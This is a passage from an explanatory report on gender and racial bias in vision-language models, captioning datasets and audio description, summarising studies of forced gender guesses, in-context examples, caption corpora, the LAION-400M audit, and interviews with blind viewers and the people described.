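The researchers then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" All four models labelled every firefighter, construction worker, delivery driver and chef "male". They also labelled 88% to 97% of hairdressers and 72% to 97% of babysitters "male". More than 90% of Americans in both jobs are women, so guessing the more likely gender would have produced "female". Make-up artists were the only group that all four models labelled mostly "female", and three models did so for nurses. One model, asked to reason before guessing, wrote that people associate flower shops with women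 and that a florist can be of any gender, and then guessed "male".

To find out where these answers come from, the researchers examined the models' internal processing. A multimodal model divides a picture into patches and turns each into a list of numbers, which passes through a series of processing layers. At each layer, the researchers converted these lists into the form the model uses for words and, for each patch, found the 20 nearest words in a balanced list of male and female terms, such as "father" and "girl". A female word counts as +1 and a male word as −1, and the patch's score is the average. For example, 14 female words and 6 male ones give a score of (14 − 6) / 20 = +0.4. The score for the whole picture is the average score of the 5% of patches that lean most strongly either way.

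For firefighters and construction workers, the score leaned male from the early layers to the last. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leaned female through the middle layers and then dropped sharply near the end, sometimes to the male side. The researchers never found the reverse, a male score in the middle layers followed by mostly "female" answers. They conclude that the later layers suppress female associations but not male ones.

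Several checks support this account. Pictures without people scored almost exactly zero, and shuffling the male and female labels on the word list removed 98% of the signal. Adding a female-leaning signal to the middle layers changed a "male" answer to "female", while adding a comparable random signal did not. This suggests that the associations influence the answer. The scores still depend on the conversion into word form, and the researchers have not tested how much a different conversion would change them.

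The late drop also appeared, though more weakly, in a version of one model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so that training doesn't seem to be the main cause. Job names don't cause it either. When the researchers gave the model only words such as "nurse" or "florist", the female signal grew in the late layers.

Clothing colour also affected the scores. A pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers, and pink scrubs, compared with blue ones, more than doubled the female signal for nurses. These scores measure the model's internal signal, not what it would have written, but a costume designer's choice of colour could plausibly change the gender given in a description.

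Most of the pictures were artificial. The researchers repeated the forced guess with real photographs of construction workers and nurses. The answers correlated closely with those for the generated pictures (0.90), but this check covered only two of the 15 jobs.

A description system would rarely face such a blunt question, and the researchers present it as a probe rather than a normal use. Narration creates milder pressure to choose a gender whenever a sentence needs a pronoun. It is unclear whether that pressure is enough to bring out the male default, since the neutral answers in the experiment came from a request to describe a single picture.

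### Examples placed in the prompt

Other material in the prompt can also influence which label a model chooses. Developers often put a few captioned sample pictures before the real task for the model to imitate, a technique known as in-context learning. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six open models on new pictures after giving them up to eight samples that showed only men, only women or equal numbers of both.

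In one task, the model had to continue a phrase such as "The doctor and" with "his" or "her". The researchers calculated the gender gap by subtracting the error rate for women from the error rate for men. In pictures of one person with an object, such as a doctor with a stethoscope, a model called MiniCPM had a gap of −27.5 points without samples, which means it made more mistakes about women. After eight samples of women, the gap was +27.2 points, which means it made more mistakes about men.

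Samples of one gender mainly raised errors about the other. In pictures of two people, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of women after eight samples of men, but for 9.7% after eight samples of women.

When the models wrote captions freely, the effect was much smaller. In the larger of two caption tests, Phi-3.5 showed the biggest difference, misgendering 2.25% of women after samples of men and 0.79% after samples of women. The models could write "person" in a free caption, which the researchers counted as correct. Samples of one gender made no difference when the models answered general questions about a picture, which seldom requires gendered words.

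Samples have to be balanced deliberately. A common method picks the samples that most resemble the new picture. The main caption collection had about twice as many men as women, and the method picked mostly men from it. Even with a balanced collection, the method sometimes reintroduced the skew.

A developer who relied on CLIPScore, a standard measure of how well a caption fits its picture, could easily miss the problem. Scores averaged between 25 and 35, and changing the samples given to the model never moved them by more than 0.67.

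Video systems also use something like these samples. DescribePro, for instance, includes its earlier descriptions in each new prompt. The experiment's results don't carry over directly, because these descriptions have no pictures and often concern the same people. But if the first ten minutes of a film follow only men, the experiment suggests that a woman who then walks in is somewhat more likely to be misgendered. In free narration, the increase would probably be closer to the one or two points found for captions than to the much larger shifts in the pronoun task.

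### Self-reported labels and the shortage of video

A few datasets record what people say about themselves. The largest recent one with still images is FHIBE, which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues built at Sony AI and described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025). It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, all of whom consented to this use. The participants reported their own pronouns and ancestry.

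The pronouns are the information a narrator needs, and they also allow a test that FairFace doesn't. The main participants contributed an average of about six photographs each, so a researcher could check whether a model uses the right pronoun for the same person in every photograph, as a description system should from shot to shot.

Race and ethnicity are harder to check. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* lists regions of ancestry such as Eastern Africa and South America, and participants could choose more than one. Someone with South American ancestry may or may not be Hispanic, so FHIBE can't be used to check whether a model is right to call them that. Sorting people by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone also produces many small groups, 1,234 in all, with a median of nine pictures each.

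*Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021) introduced Casual Conversations, the main video dataset for these tests. Its first version has more than 45,000 videos of 3,011 paid actors. The actors reported their own age and gender, and the dataset also labels their apparent skin type. Only 0.1% chose "Other" as their gender, which is about three people, too few to estimate an error rate. The second version has 5,567 people and adds labels including language and location. Neither version has self-reported race to compare with a model's answer.

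*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) uses both versions to test four models that accept pictures, sound and video on tasks that include estimating people's demographic traits. It is one of the few recent tests to include video. Every error rate given above, from *Gender Shades* to the in-context experiments, comes from still images.

Even these videos are much simpler than a television programme. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues note that people in the second version face the camera, mostly indoors, with only their head and shoulders in view. A model that processes audio can also use their voices as a cue, though a voice doesn't establish gender. The clips also have nobody like Ruiz's colleague, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a system can match a spoken "she" to the right person.

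## What studies of captions show about whose identity gets mentioned

Most of the tests so far required a model to name a gender or race. Someone writing a caption can leave both out, so captions also show when people and models mention identity unprompted, and whose identity they mention. The main studies date from 2016 to 2021 and cover photographs captioned by paid crowd workers. Captioning systems of that period learned from these captions, and later researchers have found some of the same patterns in newer models.

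### What caption writers add to a picture

Flickr30K is a collection of just over 30,000 photographs, each with five captions by crowd workers. Van Miltenburg (2016) read part of the collection's captions alongside the pictures and, in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, challenged researchers' assumption that such captions contain only what the picture shows.

One photograph shows a young blonde woman and a bald man with crossed arms, looking at each other. Only one of its five captions describes no more than this. Three of the others describe a manager or boss talking to or scolding an employee, and two of those identify the woman as the employee.

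Van Miltenburg sorts caption writers' "unwarranted inferences" into six kinds: guesses about an activity, an event, a goal, a relationship, a job or status, or an ethnicity. Writers called many dark-skinned people "African-American" whether or not the photograph came from the United States, and called people who looked Asian "Chinese" or "Japanese". Van Miltenburg found the six kinds by browsing captions, so the list doesn't show how common each one is.

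*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports that Dutch and German captions contain guesses similar to those in English ones, especially that a woman with a baby is its mother. One German caption writer described two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians.

### Who gets a racial label

To see whether workers mentioned race evenly, van Miltenburg searched the captions for phrases such as "Asian baby" and "white baby", then sorted every picture with "baby" in its captions by the child's apparent race. Captions gave a racial label to 4 of 36 Black babies (11%), 3 of 66 Asian babies (5%) and 5 of 504 white babies (1%). The first two percentages rest on seven labelled pictures, and the search would have missed wording such as "a baby with dark skin". Still, more than one of the five workers labelled most of these Black and Asian babies, while no white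 baby got a label from more than one worker.

The photographs in Flickr30K also differ in setting and activity, which might affect what workers mention. Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, removed those differences by using 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The people in the portraits all wear the same grey T-shirt, stand against a white background and have a neutral expression, and they reported their own race and gender. For each portrait, three workers in India and three in the United States each gave ten words or short phrases for its "content". The researchers sorted the answers by theme, and their race theme also covers ethnicity, nationality and religion.

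How often a worker's ten answers included at least one about race:

| Person in the portrait | US workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| Asian woman | 62% | 62% |
| Asian man | 58% | 51% |
| Black man | 42% | 44% |
| Black woman | 40% | 35% |
| Latina woman | 39% | 29% |
| Latino man | 31% | 31% |
| White man | 39% | 29% |
| White woman | 28% | 30% |

Otterbacher and colleagues conclude that workers treat white people as the default. Their figures clearly support this for Asian people, whose race workers mentioned most often, and for Black men compared with white people. The differences between white people and Black women or Latino people are too small to be statistically reliable. Workers also mentioned the race of white people in about a third of cases, probably because it is hard to come up with ten answers for a plain portrait.

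The contrast is stronger in the workers' first answers. US workers mentioned race in their first answer for 15% of Asian men and 12% of Asian women, but for 5% of white men and 2% of white women. One US worker described an Asian man as "non-american", although the database was made in the United States.

Workers mentioned gender much earlier than race, and for nearly everyone. More than half of all first answers referred to gender, compared with 6% or 7% for race. Workers were sometimes wrong about gender, and one woman's portrait received the answers "woman" and "boy".

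The largest of these studies, *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021), used COCO, a collection of photographs that many researchers have used to train and test captioning systems. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) had already drawn attention to unwarranted guesses about gender in COCO's captions. For the 2021 study, three workers judged the skin colour and apparent gender of each of 28,315 people, using a six-step skin scale and an "unsure" option. Lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned people by 7.5 to one.

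Zhao and colleagues then searched COCO's human captions for racial words. They estimated that caption writers mentioned race for 0.03% of people who appeared white and 0.54% of people who appeared Black, or 18 times as often. These figures are estimates because the skin-colour labels and the captions came from different parts of COCO, which the researchers assumed had a similar mix of people. About a quarter of the captions that called someone white also mentioned a person of another race, as in "the white woman and Black woman".

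*Women also Snowboard* (Hendricks, 2018) describes this as part of a wider reporting bias, in which people mention whatever they find unusual. For example, they write "male nurse" and "green banana" more often than such things occur.

### When silence comes to mean "white"

If a describer states race only for people who aren't white, listeners can infer that anyone without a label is white. This makes white the unmarked default. The inference is stronger when the describer follows the pattern more consistently.

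In Flickr30K, the pattern is too weak for readers to infer much about a baby's race from captions that don't mention it. Of the 606 white, Asian and Black babies that van Miltenburg counted, 83.2% are white. Leaving out the 12 babies who got a racial label raises that figure only to 84.0%. But if workers had labelled nine in ten of the Asian and Black babies and none of the white ones, 98% of the unlabelled babies would have been white, and a reader could take a missing label to mean that a baby was white.

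Audio description can easily be closer to the second case than the first, because one narrator describes many people to the same listener. After "a Black doctor" and "an Asian student", the listener has good reason to think that "a lawyer" is white. The narrator has then implied the lawyer's race without stating it, and the implication may be wrong. To prevent this, some professional rules for describers require the same treatment for everyone.

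Leaving race out of every description ends the uneven mentions, but listeners may still assume a person's race. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites experiments on masculine words used generically, in which listeners tended to imagine men even after being told the words covered everyone. Those experiments concern gender, so they don't show what listeners assume about race when a description never mentions it.

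### How annotators' guesses reach a model

Guesses about identity first enter the data when researchers collect captions. A worker has to write a sentence about a photograph of a stranger, usually with no way to mark a word as uncertain. When Zhao and colleagues offered an "unsure" option, workers were unsure about the gender of 26.6% of the people, some of whom were small or unclear in the picture. Workers contradicted each other most often about children, people with hidden faces and people who didn't fit gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair. A caption writer shown the cook from the chilli clip would face the same difficulty, but would probably write "man" or "woman" anyway.

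During training, the model receives a picture and the first words of its human caption, and assigns a probability to every possible next word. It is then penalised by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word the worker wrote, so a lower probability brings a larger penalty. Over many pictures, the model's probabilities move towards the workers' habits.

Training can lead a captioning system to repeat a common guess in every caption and drop a rare one. Suppose workers wrote "man" for 80 of 100 similar pictures of short-haired cooks, "woman" for 15 and "person" for 5. A well-trained model would give those words probabilities of about 80%, 15% and 5%. If the system always writes the most probable word, it will call all 100 cooks men. A racial label that workers used for 3 of the 100 cooks would disappear for the same reason.

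Five of the six captioning systems that Zhao and colleagues tested never used a racial word, which fits this account. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. "Japanese" appeared 69 times in the human captions but never in those of a system called AoANet, which did use "soaked", a slightly rarer word in the human captions. Perhaps it is easier to recognise that something is soaked than that it is Japanese.

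The sixth system, Transformer, used racial or cultural words in 14 captions. For 10 of those pictures, no human caption contained any such words. It described people watching a horse and carriage as "a group of indians", and added a Mexican restaurant to its caption for a picture of a farmers' market. In these cases, the model had learned to associate labels with surroundings and applied them to new pictures.

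Models can learn to associate an activity with a race even when pictures of that activity show people of different races equally often. Hendricks describes a study in which models learned to recognise basketball by the presence of a Black person, although Black and white people appeared in the basketball pictures about equally often. This was probably because white people were much more common in the rest of the collection, so the presence of a Black person helped more to distinguish basketball pictures from the others.

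Finally, developers score the model by comparing its captions with the human ones. If the workers wrote "man", a model that writes "person" usually scores lower, so scoring encourages the same guess that training did.

Captions can also differ by race without containing racial words. Zhao and colleagues matched pictures of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people by content, producing 876 images, and tested whether a simple classifier could tell the two groups apart from common words in the captions, excluding racial terms. Random guessing would rank a random pair of captions correctly half the time. The classifier did so 61.8% of the time for human captions and between 62.8% and 68.0% for the six systems. For example, the ratio of "road" to "street" in AoANet's captions was higher for darker-skinned people, a difference that is harmless in itself.

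Zhao and colleagues warn that newer systems show larger differences than older ones. Their evidence for a trend is thin, because one of the three older systems scored 65.9% on this test, higher than the 64.4% for Oscar, the newest. When the classifier used the overall meaning of the captions instead of individual words, it did much better on human captions than on those from any system.

The three studies also suggest different remedies. Van Miltenburg argues against removing bias from the captions, since that would make them less representative of how people describe pictures. Zhao and colleagues want clearer instructions, such as telling workers not to give people a gender or race. Vague instructions are probably not enough, because workers in Otterbacher and colleagues' study were asked only for the picture's content and still added personal guesses.

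Many newer training captions come from models instead of crowd workers. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) found that longer captions enriched by language models contained more gender bias and more invented details than ordinary captions. Models trained on the enriched captions amplified gender bias by 30.9% on average. Asking for more detail seems to lead to more guessing, which matters for video because describers want detail too.

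### What later models mention

Models trained on far larger collections still marked race unevenly. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a text fits a picture. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) compared its scores for "a photo of a person" with its scores for labels that also named a race or ethnicity. The plain label ranked highest for 47.9% of white people, but for 5.0% or less of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian, and Latino or Hispanic people in each group. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) reports a similar test on three collections of faces. CLIP scored "a photo of a person" above "a photo of a white person" for 51%, 54% and 33% of the white faces, so the size of the effect depends on the pictures.

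CLIP only ranks existing texts, but other models write their own descriptions. For several of these, *VisBias* (2025) lists the words that distinguish descriptions of other groups from those of white men. "Asian" was on the list for Asian people with GPT-4V, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 Vision and Midjourney, but not with GPT-4o or LLaVA-1.6. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) used closely matched pictures that differed in the person's race or gender. The words most closely tied to InstructBLIP's descriptions of Black people included "African American" and "afro", but also "prison" and "criminal". Newer models have since replaced all of these. Word lists like these also show only that descriptions differ between groups, not how often a listener would hear the difference.

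How often captions mention gender seems to have changed more. Crowd workers named a gender for most people, often before anything else, whereas most of the models that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested left it out when the picture didn't show it. The exception, LLaVA-1.6, didn't always label people male more often than female. It called 27% of the hairdressers female and 8% male.

### The LAION-400M audit

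LAION-400M contains about 400 million pictures from the web, each with its alt text, the short description a web page supplies for people who can't see the picture. Developers have used the dataset to train several versions of CLIP. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the 90.7% of the dataset that they could still download.

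A detection program first drew boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 107.5 million pictures.

Three multimodal models sorted a sample of three million boxes by gender into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". The researchers selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and trained a smaller classifier on most of them. The classifier matched the models' labels on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing, and then labelled the full collection.

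Labeling race took an extra step. The researchers chose seven groups: Black, East Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and white. For each group, they searched the alt text for related countries and terms, had the three models label a million of the pictures they found, and kept the ones the models agreed on. A classifier trained on these and on some "unclear" pictures matched the models' labels 87.4% of the time.

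Two people then checked 648 pictures. On race, the classifier's agreement with them averaged 0.638 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two people's agreement with each other was only 0.654, so the classifier did about as well as a third person would on a question that people often answer differently.

By these labels, about 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show White people, roughly four times the share that show Black people, the next largest group. The classifier marked race as "unclear" for more than half of the boxes.

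Girrbach and colleagues next collected the pictures whose alt text contained any of 63 words about crime, and compared each group's share of them with its share of the whole collection. Men's share of the crime-related pictures was 57% higher than their share of the collection. Black people's was 51% higher, and Middle Eastern people's was 206% higher, or about three times as large. The shares of white and East Asian people were both 22% lower. The word list includes "arrest", "prosecution" and "acquittal" as well as "thief" and "terrorist", so the person in the picture might be a lawyer, a victim or a police officer. Even so, training a model on these pairs exposes it to some groups beside such words much more often than others.

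The tone of the alt text also differed by gender and race. Among captions with a positive or negative tone, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% of those for women. Among racial groups, the negative share was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40%.

The researchers also had a multimodal model describe each person, and looked for topics that came up unusually often for each group. "Basketball" stood out for Black men, "firearms/weapons" for Middle Eastern men, and general subjects such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers for white people. They take the general subjects as another sign that white people are the default in the collection. Some results, such as "volcanic eruption" for Black women, are harder to interpret. The topics come from the model's descriptions rather than the original alt text, so they may partly reflect the model's tendencies.

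### What passed from the data to the models

To measure what models had learned, Girrbach and colleagues took words for types of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the pictures with that word in the alt text that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They then measured how closely CLIP associated the same word with pictures of women and men:

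CLIP's gender lean = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) ÷ standard deviation of the similarities

A positive result means CLIP associates the word more with women. Across 2,261 words, a straight line based on the data accounted for 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation in these results, depending on which set of pictures the researchers used to test CLIP. They repeated the comparison with two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, using the share of women in the pictures each version generated for each word, and the line accounted for 64% and 63% of the variation.

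This is good evidence that associations between words and gender pass from captions to models. The figure of 60% to 70% describes how well one set of numbers predicts another, so it doesn't show that captions cause that share of a model's gender bias. A direct test would require changing the mix of pictures and retraining CLIP. Stable Diffusion also learned from a larger collection that the researchers only expect to be similar.

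The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. The audit therefore shows that the data link some racial groups with crime, but not how much of that link the models learned.

Neither CLIP nor Stable Diffusion writes descriptions, but the findings still matter for systems that do, because some multimodal models, including LLaVA, use CLIP's image encoder. The findings don't show how much of the bias remains after these models are trained further and appears in their descriptions.

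### Can an audit avoid judging people by their looks?

The audit relies on the kind of guess about gender and race that a describer should avoid. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge this and call their labels "perceived gender" and "perceived race". They warn against using the labels to draw conclusions about individuals, and release them only on request. They also accept that using only two gender categories contributes to the erasure of non-binary people.

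For some questions, perceived race is the right thing to measure. CLIP's training data doesn't include how the people pictured identify, except where the text mentions it. If pictures of people who look Middle Eastern to most observers often come with words about crime, a model can learn that association whether or not the people are Middle Eastern. Auditors can report such a pattern across millions of pictures without making a claim about any one person, but a narrator who says "a Hispanic man" is making a claim about a specific person.

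But the labels could also distort the pattern. The race classifier was trained on pictures that the researchers had found using words such as country names, so it may have learned to rely on clothing and settings as well as faces. If it tends to label people in desert or military scenes as Middle Eastern, it will exaggerate the link between Middle Eastern people and violence. This is a realistic possibility, because the researchers noticed that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. Agreement between the three models doesn't rule it out, because they may share a stereotype.

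The alternatives all have drawbacks. Researchers can't ask the people in 107 million web pictures how they identify. They can ask volunteers and then test a finished model on their portraits, as the Chicago Face Database and FHIBE allow, but that doesn't show what was in the training data. Counting pronouns and racial words in the text avoids judging faces, but it misses everyone whose identity the writer didn't mention. White people are especially likely to be missed, because white is treated as the default and left unstated. Recording skin colour, as Zhao and colleagues did, stays closer to what the picture shows, but lighting changes how skin looks, and skin colour can't separate, say, South Asian from Latino people.

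## What blind viewers and the people described say they want

Crowd workers who caption photographs mostly decide for themselves whether to mention race or gender. Several groups of researchers have instead asked blind viewers and the people described what they want. Blind viewers tend to want more information about how people look, while the people described want a say in the wording. A describer can often satisfy both by asking the person on screen how they want to be described. Disagreements are harder to resolve when nobody can ask the person, or when the person would rather not answer.

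### Whom the researchers asked

*It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 25 people who use screen readers, software that reads on-screen text aloud. The interviews were about photographs on social media, not video. All 25 people belonged to groups that others often misidentify. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, 11 were transgender, non-binary or agender, and three of the 25 were in both groups. They could therefore speak both as people who listen to descriptions and as people who are described.

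*Describing Diversity* (Hutchinson, Thompson and Cock, 2020) is a study of theatre, mainly in Britain, for Royal Holloway, University of London, and VocalEyes, a charity that provides audio description. The researchers surveyed 71 blind and visually impaired people, 80 describers and 68 theatre professionals, and interviewed 22 people from the same three groups. They also read 26 audio introductions, 10- to 15-minute talks that describe the set, costumes and characters before a play begins.

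*It's Kind of Context Dependent* (Jiang, Jung and colleagues, 2024) deals most directly with video. The researchers surveyed 85 blind and low-vision people about what they watch, then interviewed 15 of them and played them clips.

The American Foundation for the Blind ran a much larger survey in 2025. Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Quagmire*, report on 1,735 adults who use AI, including 368 who are blind or have low vision. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, look more closely at the 622 who use AI to describe pictures and videos or to read text aloud. They give no results on how people want AI to describe someone's race, gender or looks, and none of the survey's five research questions covers this. The closest they come is mentioning that some people use AI to identify the mood of people in photos. The survey is useful for understanding how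 much blind people rely on these tools, but the three smaller studies are more informative about what people want to hear.

Small interview studies are good at showing that a wish exists and why people have it. One blind viewer who wants to know which characters are Black is enough to disprove the idea that blind people have no use for the information. But these studies don't reliably show how common a wish is. Six of the 25 people Bennett and colleagues interviewed wanted AI descriptions of appearance released despite the risk of bias. Even if the researchers had picked the 25 at random, the true share could plausibly be from about 10% to 45%.

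These studies did not choose their participants at random. Bennett, who is blind, recruited people through her contacts in activist groups, and the researchers expect that these participants were more comfortable discussing identity than most people. VocalEyes found many of its respondents through its own newsletter and social media, and only 2% of respondents called themselves Black. Counts of the topics that came up in open conversation are an even rougher measure of what participants care about, because someone may care about a topic without mentioning it.

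### When listeners want to know

Nineteen of the 25 people Bennett and colleagues interviewed said that appearance matters to them when people are discussing identity. That includes conversations about policing or housing, where race is relevant even if nobody mentions it. About half wanted to know who is represented in the media, and about half wanted to know who else is in a room or an online group. Ten wanted the information when looking for a particular perspective, for example in a book by an author with a certain background.

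Their reasons were practical. An Indian woman whom the researchers call Sophie found out late, from a remark about unequal pay, that a colleague was Black. She thought they could have talked about such things sooner. Hoang, a father, plays a film with audio description before his children watch it so that he can discuss with them how it portrays race, gender and disability. He cannot check the description when it is vague or stereotyped.

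Several theatregoers told Hutchinson and colleagues something similar. One wanted to be able to discuss casting with friends afterwards if it was "visibly obvious to everybody else". Others thought the information unnecessary. Describers reported that listeners often ignore details they don't need, and Hutchinson and colleagues take this as a reason to include the information.

Some of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed were less sure that extra detail is harmless. Sophie pointed out that a sighted person may look at a photograph without thinking about race, whereas a description that always mentions race draws every listener's attention to it. Marvelette worried that such descriptions would encourage prejudice among blind people. Yvonne feared that they would pressure people from minorities to disclose more about themselves than they wanted to.

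The kind of video also matters. Jiang and colleagues asked their 15 interviewees about videos they had watched recently and about clips of 90 seconds or less:

| Kind of video | What viewers most wanted described |
|---|---|
| How-to | Actions, tools and ingredients, in precise detail |
| Educational | Diagrams, on-screen text, settings and subjects |
| Short clips on social media | Who is there and what they are doing, then clothing and setting |
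| Music videos | People, actions, outfits, setting and visual effects |
| Videos from friends and family | People or pets and what they are doing |
| Television and film | Characters' appearance, actions, clothing, expressions and settings |

The chilli clip is a how-to video. Someone who wants to cook the dish needs to hear how many chillies go in and how finely to cut them, so a draft that begins "A Hispanic man" opens with ethnicity and gender, which this viewer probably didn't ask about. The same viewer might care about the cook's background when deciding whose Oaxacan recipes to follow. But a guess based on skin and a surname wouldn't help, because the viewer wants to know where the cook's knowledge comes from.

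Race came up mainly in discussions of television drama. Felix, a blind film critic, said that descriptions mention a character's race only when the character isn't white, so listeners assume that everyone else is white. Interviewees generally liked descriptions that included race, and cited the period drama *Bridgerton* as a good example. Jiang and colleagues studied video accessibility as a whole and did not ask people to choose between a racial label and a description of skin tone.

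Blind viewers don't always want neutral descriptions. Diana's wife used to pause a reality dating show to describe the contestants bluntly, and Diana typed up the descriptions for blind friends, who loved them. Diana wanted to know whether a contestant who acted vain was good-looking. Her friends knew whose opinion they were reading, but a listener who hears an AI system say "Hispanic" has no similar way to judge where the word came from.

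### Which words to use

Everyone Bennett and colleagues interviewed wanted to be described in the words they use for themselves. They thought a describer who knows the person should ask, and that a gender stated on the person's social media profile is an acceptable substitute for asking. Many of the actors, describers and theatregoers in the VocalEyes project also favoured asking. Hutchinson and colleagues advise describers to name an actor's ethnicity, disability or gender where they can, with the actor's input, because naming it reduces ambiguity and avoids erasing it.

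How people describe themselves can depend on who is listening. Several of the 25 said "person of color" in mostly white or professional company but "Black" or "brown" among friends. Some non-binary and transgender people gave strangers a one-word answer or didn't mention gender at all. Danielle, a transgender woman, was still working out whether that term would remain right for her. A self-description therefore shows how a person wants to be known in a particular setting and time. A system that copies it from a private group into a public video could expose the person, even if the word is correct.

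When the describer can't confirm someone's identity, 24 of the 25 preferred concrete visual details to identity labels. Bennett and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of someone walking down a street with a cane. Because they know how this person identifies, they can write "a Black, disabled, non-binary person". A describer who didn't know could write "a person with darker skin", and for an audience of friends, "Leila" might be enough. "Dark brown skin" would be better than "darker skin", which compares Leila with an unstated lighter person.

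Agreement among 24 of 25 people is striking even in a small sample, but the researchers had chosen people from groups that describers often misidentify. Two of the 25 objected that describing someone without assuming an identity isn't how people normally talk and withholds information from blind people. They argued that a sighted describer who has made an assumption should share it. A few transgender and non-binary participants wanted describers to assume their gender and get it right, because that would affirm it. Being called "a person" could feel to them like a refusal to recognise them.

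Some participants worried that calling skin "light" or "dark" feeds colourism (prejudice based on skin shade). Hoang asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who has never perceived colour. Eight of the 25 participants had no visual memories of people's features, so this is a common difficulty.

One theatregoer told Hutchinson and colleagues more bluntly that listeners learn nothing from "dark skin and curly hair" when the actor looks African Caribbean. The complaint was partly about unequal treatment, because the same describers would mention a white actor's high cheekbones, blue eyes and pert nose. Describers also disagreed. One said that a character who appears African-Caribbean could be African-American, so the describer should report only what is visible. Another replied, in effect, that "dark brown skin" could mean Arab, Italian, Indian or Caribbean, and that a describer ought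 to be clear.

That ambiguity is a real drawback, but the picture is ambiguous too. If what the describer can see fits four ancestries, naming one makes the description clearer but no better supported. The theatregoer's objection is much stronger when the script or the actor has established the character's background, because the description then omits known information. Another theatregoer heard a description that dwelt on a character's outfits, inferred that the character was trans, and was still unsure when the researchers asked. Whether that description was at fault depends on whether the play had made the character's gender clear.

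When the facts are available, a describer can give both a label and a trait. Marvelette tells blind people that she is Latina and has caramel-brown skin, because she has met white blind people who didn't know that brown skin comes in many shades.

### Treating everyone alike

Listeners and performers both dislike descriptions that mention race or disability only for some people. Hutchinson and colleagues found such descriptions in the work of trained professionals. In the audio introductions they read, describers never mentioned skin colour if all the characters were white. In plays with both Black and white actors, describers almost always indicated that someone was Black but often left out that someone was white. They used many adjectives for white skin but few for Black skin and hair, and they described women's bodies at greater length than men's. The sample came from one organisation's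 archive, but it shows that professionals, as well as hurried crowd workers, can treat being white as a default that needs no mention.

An actor told the researchers that describing only the people "on one side" of a characteristic doesn't seem fair. An actor also said that describing everyone in full would be a lot of information and could sound clinical. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest setting a default for each production. If the whole cast is white, the introduction says so once. If most of the actors are people of colour, the introduction says that, and later identifies a white actor as white. If the cast is a real mixture, the describer identifies everyone in this way.

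Fryer adds that equitable descriptions don't have to be equally long. Cinderella deserves more words than a palace footman because the audience spends more time looking at her, but a describer can still mention skin tone for both.

This works in the theatre because describers can consult the company before they release the introduction. An AI system that opened a stranger's video with "everyone here is white" would be making an unsupported claim about the identity of every person on screen. It could instead start with a visible trait, such as "Everyone in this video has pale skin", and then mention skin tone for any exceptions.

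An introduction would also help when there is little time for description. The eleven-word description of the cook is too long for a two-second pause, but it would fit in a text that viewers could read before or after the video. Ruiz could write her own entry in that text. Several of the people Jiang and colleagues interviewed asked for this kind of separate material, for science fiction and exercise videos as well as reality shows.

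### Access against dignity

Fryer draws on an account of human rights as based on both access and dignity, and argues that the two can conflict in audio description. Distinguishing people in more detail gives the listener a richer experience, but it also exposes more of the features for which those people face stigma. Leaving those features out leads to the erasure that Fryer also warns against. The article is a conceptual argument with no new data, and Fryer worked as a describer on the VocalEyes project, so it doesn't independently confirm that project's findings.

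Hutchinson and colleagues report two cases of such a conflict. In one, describers referred to non-binary performers by the wrong gender because they thought listeners might take "they" to mean several people. That worry is reasonable, but a describer can often avoid the problem by repeating the character's name. In the other, a listener met an actor before a show, recognised them from the audio introduction and said something like "Ah, so you are the curvy one". The actor wasn't offended, but the theatre asked VocalEyes to prevent it from happening again.

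Asking people how they want to be described can also hurt them. One theatre professional told Hutchinson and colleagues that an actor could feel humiliated if a describer told them they looked trans and asked whether they were. VocalEyes therefore sends every cast member the same questionnaire, which covers the character's pronouns and skin colour and how the actor prefers to be identified. The same question can still be harder for some people to answer. One performer recalled writing self-descriptions with colleagues and feeling, along with a person of colour in the group, that they had to "out ourselves", while the others had nothing comparable to reveal.

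Many productions now cast actors without regard to race or disability, and some theatre professionals also felt that mentioning an actor's race would give it the importance that the casting was meant to take away. In the survey, theatre professionals were less likely than describers or blind respondents to consider casting decisions relevant to a description. But a sighted audience sees the actors and can judge the casting for itself. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend a short statement about the cast at the start, with more detail only where the play calls for it. This seems a fair compromise, and many of the listeners, describers and professionals they consulted supported it.

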